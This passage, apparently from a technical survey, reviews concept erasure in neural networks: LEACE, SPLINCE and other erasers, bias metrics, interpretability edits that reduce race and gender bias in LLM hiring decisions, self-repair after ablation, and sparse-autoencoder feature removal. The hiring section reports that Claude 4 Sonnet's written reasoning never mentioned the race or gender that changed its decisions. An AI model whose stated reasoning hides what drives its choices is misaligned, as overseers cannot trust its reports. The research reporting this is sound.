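The direct test is to give the erased representations to a profession classifier and compare how often it correctly identifies women's and men's professions. Belrose and colleagues did this in *LEACE*. Erasure narrowed the gap between women and men, but refitting the classifier brought back much of it. Before the refitting, erasure also lowered the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392.

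In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) ran a similar test on all 28 professions. They first fine-tuned BERT to predict professions, whereas Belrose and colleagues had left it unchanged.

| Readout | Accuracy, unchanged BERT | TPR gap, unchanged BERT | Accuracy, fine-tuned BERT | TPR gap, fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
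| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 | 81.3% | 0.142 |
| After LEACE, same readout | 77.3% | 0.084 | 81.1% | 0.121 |
| After LEACE, refitted readout | 78.1% | 0.158 | 81.6% | 0.131 |

Refitting undid about two thirds of the benefit with the unchanged BERT and half with the fine-tuned one. But LEACE had reduced the gap much less with the fine-tuned BERT, by only 15%. The two teams may not have combined the professions' gaps in the same way, so the changes in the gap are easier to compare than its size. Even so, the large reduction with the unchanged BERT doesn't seem to be typical of LEACE.

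### Why a refitted readout can bring bias back

LEACE equalises the average representations of women and men over the whole dataset, but the TPR gap compares women and men within each profession, where the averages can still differ.

Suppose that 10% of the men and 2% of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and that one component of the erased representation reflects surgical vocabulary. This component averages 1.0 for male surgeons, 0.6 for female surgeons, 0 for other men and 0.09 for other women. The overall average is 0.1 for both men and women, so a logistic regression trained to predict gender learns nothing from this component. But among surgeons, the average is still 0.4 higher for men.

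How much this lead matters depends on the readout's weights. The original readout learned its weights while the representation still contained gender, and it may have relied partly on gender to predict who is a surgeon. A refitted readout has to rely on other features. If it doubles the weight on surgical vocabulary, it also doubles the lead that vocabulary gives men in the surgeon score. The training doesn't penalise this gap because the readout is trained only to predict professions. This is a plausible explanation for the rise from 0.084 to 0.158, but the experiment didn't test it.

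Giving men and women the same average score overall can conflict with treating them equally within each profession, and so would perfect erasure. A larger share of the men than of the women are surgeons, so LEACE can equalize the average surgeon score overall only by making men's and women's averages differ within professions.

### Preserving what predicts the task

The same correlation between gender and profession means that erasing gender can remove information about professions. Holstege and colleagues designed a linear eraser to prevent this, called SPLICE in the preprint and SPLINCE in the published version. Like LEACE, it makes the covariance between the representation and the concept zero while changing the representation as little as possible. It has one further constraint, which is that the covariance between the representation and the task label must stay exactly as it was. For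 centred data the solution is:

*r*(*x*) = *W*⁺*V*(*U*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*U*ᵀ*Wx*

*W* whitens the data, as in LEACE. The columns of *U* span the whitened directions that are uncorrelated with the concept. The columns of *V* span the directions that covary with the task, plus those unrelated to both task and concept. The formula requires that no whitened direction of covariance with the task coincide with a whitened direction of covariance with the concept.

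SPLINCE and LEACE give different results for a whitened representation (*p*, *q*) in which gender covaries only with *p*, while profession has a covariance of 0.6 with *p* and 0.8 with *q*. LEACE turns (*p*, *q*) into (0, *q*), so the first component's covariance with profession falls from 0.6 to zero. SPLINCE turns it into (0.75*q*, *q*), so that covariance stays at 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

However, the two edited representations contain the same information, since both depend only on *q*. A new linear readout can therefore make the same predictions from either one. Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections delete the same directions, and the training loss has a unique best solution and no penalty on large weights, the refitted readouts make identical predictions. So if a developer refits the readout this way, switching from LEACE to SPLINCE can't reduce the bias that returns.

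The choice between SPLINCE and LEACE matters if the readout stays fixed, or if refitting includes a penalty on large weights. To test the second case, Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish professors from everyone else in the biographies. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being a man in the training data, up to a setting where 90% of men were professors and 90% of women were not, and removed this correlation from the test data. As the training correlation grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy for the combination of gender and label with the worst results. At the 90% setting, LEACE kept only 7% of the representation's covariance with the profession label, measured by squared length, while SPLINCE kept all of it by design. When they made the penalty very small, the advantage disappeared,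 as the theorem predicts.

SPLINCE's advantage also disappeared on the full dataset of 28 professions. With a fixed readout, the gap was 0.124 after SPLINCE and 0.121 after LEACE, and after refitting the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Holstege and colleagues suggest that gender and profession may not be correlated strongly enough in this dataset for SPLINCE to help. SPLINCE seems mainly useful when a concept and a task are strongly correlated, and even then it protects accuracy more directly than fairness.

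A fixed readout suits language models because retraining their last layer takes a lot of compute. Holstege and colleagues gave three Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of *he* and *she* as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score, high for *plumber*, and a factual score, high for *waiter* and low for *waitress*. In the unedited Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of *he* by 3.59, and the same rise in the factual score multiplied them by 15.71.

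They then erased the stereotype score. Its multiplier, where 1 means no effect, fell to 0.85 with LEACE and 0.79 with SPLINCE, so both edits removed the stereotype's effect and slightly overshot. The factual multiplier fell to 12.14 with LEACE but rose to 24.27 with SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore made the model respond more strongly to factual gender than it had before, even though it keeps the covariance with factual gender constant.

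Holstege and colleagues also used WinoBias, a set of sentences that each contain two professions and a pronoun. In one, a mechanic gives a clerk a present because "he" won the lottery, and the model has to name the profession that "he" refers to. Half the sentences match gender stereotypes and half contradict them. They erased the difference between these two kinds of sentence from the last layer while preserving covariance with the 40 professions. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three Llama models, especially on sentences that contradict a stereotype. When they edited more layers of Llama 2 7B, its performance declined.

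### Deep classifiers on erased representations

A nonlinear eraser might remove any bias that linear erasure leaves behind. Saillenfest and Lemberger tested this with LEOPARD, which deletes directions until the representations of women and men have similar distributions. They trained new neural networks to predict professions from the edited representations, so the fair comparison is with LEACE after refitting. The last column is the sum, over all 28 professions, of the differences between the share of women and the share of men that the classifier assigned to each.

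| Dimensions kept | Profession accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Difference in assigned professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 |
| 350 | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 |

Keeping 350 dimensions reduced the gap by a third and lowered accuracy by almost seven percentage points. Keeping only 250 lowered accuracy further without reducing the gap any more. The low gap at 50 dimensions is hard to interpret, because a classifier that labels everyone a professor would have a gap of zero. As a classifier gets worse, its gap can also shrink just because it recognises fewer people of either gender.

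The last column also suggests that some gender information remained. If women and men were equally common, a difference of 0.29 would let someone guess gender correctly from the predicted profession about 57% of the time. The nonlinear probe on the same 50-dimensional representations scored only 54.1%, so it probably missed some gender information that was present in the decisions.

Erasure again reduced accuracy less when the concept and the task were unrelated, here the dialect and sentiment of tweets. With 75 dimensions left, the TPR gap for sentiment fell from 0.150 to 0.101, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 73.5%. Two older nonlinear erasers did better, with gaps of about 0.07 and an accuracy of 73.9%.

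### Do bias scores predict biased decisions?

Many studies of bias compute a score from the representations and assume that lowering it will make applications fairer, without measuring the decisions themselves. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

Their score for representations was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It starts with two sets of target words, such as career and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words *A* and female words *B*. For each target word *w* it computes:

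*s*(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to *A* − average similarity of *w* to *B*

The test sums *s* over each target set, subtracts one sum from the other, and divides the result by a standard deviation. A large score means, for example, that career words are closer to male words than family words are.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues reduced and increased the bias in word vectors to get a range of bias scores. One method changed how often stereotypical sentences occurred in the training text, and another moved vectors closer together or further apart after training. They avoided subtracting a gender direction because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that this leaves a word's neighbours largely in place. They then trained systems on the vectors for two tasks, working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech, and measured how precision and recall differed between groups. They used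 two types of word vectors and tested both tasks in English and hate speech detection in Spanish as well.

The correlation between WEAT and the bias in these applications was moderately high in a few conditions, but absent or negative in most.

The two measurements may have disagreed partly because they covered different biases. WEAT's standard word lists concern topics such as careers and the arts, which have little to do with hate speech. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests themselves. The correlation was then moderate to high for pronouns in WinoBias, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on WinoBias differed by about 0.1 between sentences that match stereotypes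 and those that don't. So WEAT with matched word lists can help to rank word vectors by bias, but a score of zero doesn't mean that the decisions are unbiased.

Results for newer language models, which represent a word differently depending on its context, are also mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared several bias scores with the bias of five models fine-tuned on the biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the models' bias, and a test based on stereotypical sentence pairs correlated less strongly, but five models are too few to estimate a correlation well. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022), which covers toxicity, sentiment and stereotypes, warns that developers who rely on scores from the representations may miss bias in the finished system.

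### Hiring decisions by language models

A large language model can make a decision without a new readout, so no refitting step brings the bias back. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, provide strong evidence that a linear edit can reduce bias in this setting. They gave models real résumés from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They varied the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or white and a male or female candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions of the same résumés. Unlike the TPR gap, this measure does not require judging who deserved an interview.

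Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the average racial gaps in the four open-weight models were no more than about two percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and the culture description from its careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to almost 12 points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points also appeared in the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever a substantial bias appeared, it favoured Black over white and female over male candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

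The contrast may be partly because the models accepted most candidates in the simple setting, which left less room for bias to show. Gemma-2 27B accepted about 95% of candidates in that setting and about 80% with Meta's description, while Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%. A slight preference can change more decisions when more candidates are near the borderline.

Asking the commercial models to reason before answering largely removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no case where the model's written reasoning mentioned either. For one résumé, the model treated a Black woman's long government career as transferable experience but counted the same career against a white man.

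The internal edit is a relative of LEACE. Karvonen and Marks applied it to the open-weight models as follows:

1. Run the model on synthetic descriptions of people, and average its representations for each racial group at each layer.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation, and rescale the result to length one. Call this direction *u*.
3. Find *b*, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections on *u*.
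4. While the model reads a résumé, replace every representation *v* with *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

They did the same for gender. After step 4, every representation has the same projection on *u*, at every layer and for every word. This doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, because the division in step 2 generally makes *u* point in a slightly different direction from the difference between the group averages. Some of that difference therefore remains, and a linear probe might find it. Karvonen and Marks aimed to change the hiring decisions and explicitly did not try to remove every trace of race and gender.

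The table gives the racial gap in interview rates with Meta's description, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a higher rate for Black candidates. The résumés in the last two columns had no names, and a college affiliation suggested the candidate's race.

| Model | Names, instruction only | Names, with edit | Colleges, instruction only | Colleges, with edit |
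|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |

These large improvements didn't depend on Meta's text. With General Motors' description and a demand for the top 10%, the largest racial gap for any model and instruction fell from 9.5 to 1.8 points.

The averages make the edit look somewhat better than it is, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the edit, Mistral's racial gap under individual instructions ranged from 3.2 points in favour of white candidates to 1.8 in favour of Black ones. Gemma-3 12B's gender gap under one instruction grew with the edit, from 3.6 to 5.4 points in favour of women. Gaps of this size may partly be noise, because there were little more than a hundred résumés, but an employer would use a single prompt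 and not the average of four.

The edit can also change how selective a model is. Without it, Gemma-3 12B selected 48% of the white candidates and 59% of the Black candidates for interviews. With it, the model selected 67% of both. Removing the bias alone would not raise both rates above 59%, so the edit must have affected something else in the decision. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 for the other three models. A cruder edit that set the projection to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

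### When names are absent

The college experiment matters because many employers hide names to prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white and in the same two cities. That line alone produced gaps of up to 13 points under one instruction.

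A college can also signal prestige and other things besides race, but the edit removed most of the gap using a racial direction computed from texts unrelated to these colleges. This suggests that the models inferred race from the college and that the inference affected their decisions. It also shows that an edit inside the model can reduce the effect of a proxy that no one has listed in advance, which neither deleting names nor setting a weight to zero can do. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit overcorrected under one instruction, turning an 8.6-point advantage for the historically Black colleges into a 4.5-point disadvantage.

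The experiment tested only four colleges as proxies and did not cover subtler ones, such as a candidate's choice of words. The edit might also generalise less well if the direction were found by another method. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who used a trained search to locate racial information in two smaller models and then erased it. This roughly halved the bias, but the erasure generalised poorly to prompts with a different format. Partly for that reason, Karvonen and Marks took their directions from synthetic data and used the real résumés to test whether the edit generalises. Their prompts still lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include, and covered only two racial groups and two genders.

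## Whether the network stops using the concept

Karvonen and Marks edited language models to change their decisions. The same kind of edit can test whether a network relies on a concept, but the result is easy to misread. The output may change because the edit also removed other information, or it may stay the same only because later layers compensated for the loss.

### Erasing a concept at one layer

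In amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues, the researcher erases a property from one layer's representations, runs the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and measures how much the output changes. Because almost any edit does some harm, the researcher repeats the test after deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions. Only damage greater than in this control counts as evidence that the network uses the property.

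Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a model trained to predict words from their context. They used INLP to erase six properties from the last layer, one at a time. The table shows how often BERT then predicted the right word. Without any erasure, it was right 94% of the time, because this version of the test included the word itself in the input.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased |
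|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The result is clearest for the 12 parts of speech. Erasing part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while deleting 264 random directions lowered it by about 4. A linear probe easily found phrase boundaries, against a majority baseline of about 59%, but erasing them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. BERT may still have used them in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from other layers, accuracy fell most for the middle layers.

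The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions was enough to ruin its predictions. With the word hidden, accuracy was 4.7% whether the deleted directions encoded grammatical relations or were random. By the method's own standard, that is no evidence that BERT uses those relations.

BERT's mistakes are further evidence that it had lost grammar in particular. With the word hidden, erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%, but on nouns only from 42.9% to 34.3%. Losing grammar should hurt conjunctions more, because knowing the hidden word's part of speech leaves only a few candidates for a conjunction but thousands for a noun. In some sentences, BERT also replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

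As another check, the researchers gave BERT the erased labels as an extra input and retrained its output layer. If INLP had removed only the property, this should restore accuracy. With the word visible, accuracy for the 12 parts of speech recovered to 97.3%, about what the same retraining achieved on unedited vectors. For grammatical relations it recovered only to 73.8%, so INLP had removed other information too.

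The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion about where a network uses a property. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, with the words visible. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11. INLP's result is harder to attribute to part of speech because it deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE.

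Belrose and colleagues' random control deleted 18 directions, far too few to show what deleting 360 would do. In an earlier study, Elazar and colleagues subtracted the damage done by deleting an equal number of random directions. They too found the greatest effect at layer 11, a loss of 41 points, although they used INLP. Much of the damage at layer 6 therefore probably came from deleting so many directions rather than from removing the concept.

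### Why later layers can hide the effect

Elazar and colleagues also trained new probes on the layers after the edited one. When they erased part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, linear probes in later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. When they erased it from one of the remaining layers, the probes scored 17 to 46 points below. INLP leaves nonlinear traces of a property, which later layers can make linear again, so the network may keep using the property even if linear probes could not detect it just after the edit.

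Networks can also compensate for the loss of a whole component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect* with a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced one layer's output with that layer's output for a different prompt. They then measured how much every other layer contributed to the logit of the model's preferred answer, which is the answer's score before conversion to a probability.

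Replacing an attention layer, which moves information between words, often changed the contributions of later layers. Another attention layer would raise the same answer's score, or logit, by more than before. Some later feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately and normally lower the leading answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which some researchers had suspected of causing the effect.

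Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon when they removed single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, while models processed ordinary text. They defined self-repair as:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right word, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Measured self-repair varied greatly from word to word and was sometimes larger than the head's direct contribution.

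Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from rescaling. Before the model computes its final scores, it divides the vector by a number proportional to the vector's size. Removing a head usually makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and whatever remains in the vector has a larger effect on the scores.

More recent work suggests that much of the rest is also a side effect of normal processing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose that each later unit *r* responds to a signal according to a fixed rule:

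*E*ᵣ(*λ*) = *own*ᵣ + *γ*ᵣ*λ*

Here *λ* is how far the experimenter turns the signal up or down, and *γ*ᵣ is a constant the unit has before anyone removes anything. If *γ*ᵣ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. Suppose a signal adds 1.0 to a logit and a counterweight subtracts 0.4. Removing the signal also removes the counterweight's effect, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 1.0, and 40% of the loss appears to have been repaired. Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later directions in four models from different families, and 68 followed the rule. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) likewise reports that layers correct one another on nearly all tokens in ordinary use.

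Some networks have real backups as well as counterweights. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches for attention heads that matter only after the main heads have been removed. To measure a candidate's role, the researchers removed the main heads, then compared performance with the candidate free to respond and with its output frozen. Their score for finding backups correlated positively with this measure in 11 of 12 tests. A backup is a bigger problem than a counterweight for someone trying to remove a capability, because it is a second way of producing the same behaviour.

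Compensation also depends on the location of the edit. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data, but one of them, TabPFN(2.5), typically did not recover from edits to its early layers. Because a network may compensate for a single edit, a small effect is weak evidence that it did not use the concept, and even a large effect may understate how much the network relied on it.

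### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing addresses part of this problem by erasing the concept again before each layer. Belrose and colleagues do this in order:

1. Fit LEACE to the vectors entering the first layer, and apply it to them.
2. Run that layer on the edited vectors.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit to the vectors entering the next layer, apply it, and continue to the end of the network.

The order matters because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive. If all the erasers were fitted to the unedited network and then switched on at once, they might miss part of the concept. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because it deletes so many directions at every layer that a language model's output becomes gibberish.

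The researchers scrubbed part of speech from seven language models. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that software had labelled by part of speech, and tested on a separate sample of the same size. They measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The table shows four of the models. Its last column gives the loss for a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each token is.

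| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech multiplied the loss of LLaMA 7B by 2.5 and that of Pythia 12B by 5, while random erasure had almost no effect on either model. This is strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded grammar.

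It is harder to tell how heavily the models rely on part of speech. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than the predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only its grammar should still be able to favour common words, so the edit probably disrupted other things as well. Results with SAL, an older eraser, suggest how large this other damage can be. Like LEACE, SAL stops linear probes from finding part of speech, but it doesn't adjust for correlations between the components of the vectors. With SAL, the loss of LLaMA 7B rose to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues conclude that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech. The experiment with LEACE may overestimate it too, by an unknown amount.

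The random control can't show whether the network stops using the concept, because a few random directions, out of the thousands in a large model, usually carry little of the information the model uses. A stricter control would erase another property that is equally prominent in the vectors.

Part of speech is also an unusually broad concept, relevant to every word. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks that the model's behaviour changes as expected. If behaviour didn't change in such a test, the result would be ambiguous, because the network's layers could still use the nonlinear traces of the concept that LEACE leaves behind.

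### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored edits separately on how thoroughly they change the target property (completeness) and how little they change other properties (selectivity). They tested BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other property was whether the nearby noun, "keys", is singular or plural, which should not affect the verb.

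They read both properties from the edited vectors using validation probes. They had trained these on separate, unedited data in which the two properties were unrelated, so that neither probe could rely on the wrong noun. Let *d* be the distance between two sets of probabilities, calculated as half the sum of their absolute differences. For the removal of a property with *k* possible values:

completeness = 1 − *k* ÷ (*k* − 1) × *d*(probe's output after the edit, equal probabilities)

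selectivity = 1 − *d*(probe's output after the edit, its output before) ÷ largest possible *d*

The first formula uses the probe for the target property, and the second uses the probe for the other property. For example, if the target probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, the distance from equal probabilities is 0.4 and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so it is low if either score is low. This matters because an edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but doesn't remove the target property.

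In BERT's final layer, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity, and RLACE did about the same. AlterRep, which uses INLP's probes to switch the property to its opposite value instead of deleting it, scored 1.00 and 0.72. This gave AlterRep a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.46 for INLP. Nonlinear edits that also switch the property were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but in the final layer they damaged the other property more. No method was reliable at every layer.

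These scores are compatible with the finding that linear probes fail after erasure, because the earlier tests trained new probes on the erased vectors, whereas Canby and colleagues kept the old ones. An old probe can still give confident outputs that carry no information about the subject. For example, if it gave "singular" a probability of 0.95 for every sentence, completeness would be only 0.1. Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the probes have never seen vectors like the erased ones because every subject in a real sentence is singular or plural.

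That is a reason not to take 0.33 as the share of the concept removed, and to be cautious about amnesic probing. Like the validation probes, the network's later layers learned from unedited vectors, so their response to vectors that no sentence produces may be poor evidence about normal use.

Switching a property avoids some of this difficulty because the network has seen plural subjects before. BERT originally chose the right verb 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep lowered this by nearly 100 percentage points at most settings. The size of this drop can't be fairly compared with the drop from removal, because a successful switch should make the model choose the wrong verb every time, while perfect removal should leave it guessing.

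Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues obtained better scores without training a probe for the edit in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026). To change "is" to "are", their method moves the final vector in the direction that most increases the logit of "are" relative to the logit of "is". On sentences from the same collection, its reliability was 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, the scores were 0.89 and 0.49.

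These results are better evidence of control over the output than of what the network uses. At the last layer, the direction of the edit is the readout weights for "are" minus those for "is", so a large enough edit will make the model prefer "are" even if the model never represented the number of the subject.

### Removing named features

Another way to limit collateral damage is to divide the representation into smaller parts and remove only the unwanted ones. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features from a long list, and people can often recognise what activates each one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) uses these features in a method called SHIFT.

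In "Sparse Feature Circuits", researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's representations of biographies of male professors and female nurses only, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's decisions, read text that activated each one, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. Many of these 55 promoted words associated with women. The researchers switched them off and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

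| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The classifier went from mostly predicting gender to mostly predicting the profession, although nobody gave it any examples of male nurses or female professors. Removing individual neurons worked less well than removing features, even though the researchers used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons with the greatest effect on gender prediction. They chose the neurons this way because people could not interpret them.

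No one trained a new gender probe on the edited representations in this experiment, so those representations may still have encoded gender. The model was also tiny, and the task had only two classes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) extended the test to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and used a language model in place of the human judge. Removing up to 50 features again made a biased classifier more accurate.

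The effect may depend on how many features are removed. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers suppressed eight features of an aircraft classifier one at a time. This sometimes slightly lowered the score of the correct class but never changed the predicted class, because the evidence was spread over several features. A developer who switched off only the one feature labelled with an unwanted concept might likewise see no change in the model's predictions.

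Another successor to SHIFT, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), allows two kinds of removal. The first switches off features in the language model itself. The second sets the weight of a connection between two features to zero, but only in a simplified linear model that approximates the language model. This second kind is a readout edit to an explanation, so it can suggest which connections matter but leaves the language model unchanged.

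### When concept directions overlap

Removing one concept can also damage a related one. In the earlier example, where the vectors for "dog" and "leash" overlap, deleting the dog direction from the representation subtracts 0.6 times the dog score from the leash score, even though the developer wanted to leave the leash score unchanged.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied this in image classifiers. They first learned directions for many concepts separately, and found that concepts that often occur together, such as beards and neckties in portraits, had similar directions. They then adjusted all the directions together with the loss:

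loss = error in fitting the concepts + *α* × (sum of squared deviations of *CC*ᵀ from the identity matrix)

The rows of *C* are the concept directions, and *CC*ᵀ contains the cosine of the angle between each pair. The second term is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. Removing a component along one direction then leaves the scores for the others unchanged. If *α* is too large, the directions become perpendicular but stop representing their concepts, so the researchers also monitored how well each direction separated images with and without its concept. For most settings, they could make the directions nearly perpendicular with little loss of this separation.

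The removal test used an artificial shortcut in CelebA's blond-hair task. A timestamp appeared on 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. A white box was also added to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so that the directions for the timestamp and the box would overlap. The classifier learned to treat the timestamp as evidence of blond hair and did badly when every test image had one.

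Removing the original timestamp direction helped slightly on those images but substantially reduced accuracy on clean ones. Removing the adjusted direction instead let the classifier do well on both. The experiment used a single network with an artificial shortcut, and the researchers had labels for the timestamp, the box and 40 other concepts. Any overlap with an unlabelled concept would remain.

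Deleting the original timestamp direction completely would achieve linear guardedness, because that direction was proportional to the difference between the average vectors with and without a timestamp. Using the adjusted direction generally doesn't achieve this, but it led to better decisions, presumably because it removed enough of the timestamp to break the shortcut and left more of the evidence about hair.

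### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

All these edits act on a network that has already learned to use the concept. Belrose and colleagues suggested also applying concept scrubbing during training, so that the network would have to learn its task without the concept. Casademunt and colleagues studied a related idea, concept ablation during fine-tuning, in 2025.

SHIFT includes a small-scale version of this as an optional last step. After switching off the 55 features, Marks and colleagues trained the classifier further on the same male professors and female nurses. Gender still predicted every label, so the classifier could have relearned to use gender from any remaining traces. But its accuracy for the worst group rose from 76.0% to 89.0%, close to that of the classifier trained on balanced data, and the share of its predictions that matched gender fell from 54.0% to 52.0%.

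The features left on were mostly about the professions, so they may have been easier to learn from than any remaining trace of gender. A larger network with more training might behave differently. Belrose and colleagues warned that training could get around a linear constraint by encoding the protected concept in a completely nonlinear way.

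## What further training brings back

One direct way to test how much of an erased concept is still learnable is to train a new network to predict the concept from the erased data. Quirke and Belrose (2025) did this with images in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They edited the pixels in standard sets of small labelled pictures, such as CIFAR-10, so that simple statistics no longer distinguished the classes, then trained networks from scratch to predict the class. Earlier research suggests that networks learn from simple statistics, such as the average image of each class, before more complicated patterns, so removing the simple statistics should at least delay learning.

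### Training on erased images

Quirke and Belrose used LEACE to give every class the same average image. They devised a quadratic version, QLEACE, which also gives every class the same pixel variances and covariances. They extended the theorem on equal means to show that if every product of up to *N* pixels has the same average in each class, no polynomial of degree *N* in the pixels achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess. After QLEACE, a quadratic predictor can therefore do no better than a constant guess.

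To measure how hard the edited images were to learn from, they trained each network on increasing amounts of data, recorded its loss on held-out images for each amount, and took the area under the curve. This area is the description length, and a lower value means easier learning. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with standardised pixels. The first two networks are simple, older designs, and the last two are modern image classifiers.

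| Network | Unedited | LEACE | QLEACE | Label-free quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 8.94 |
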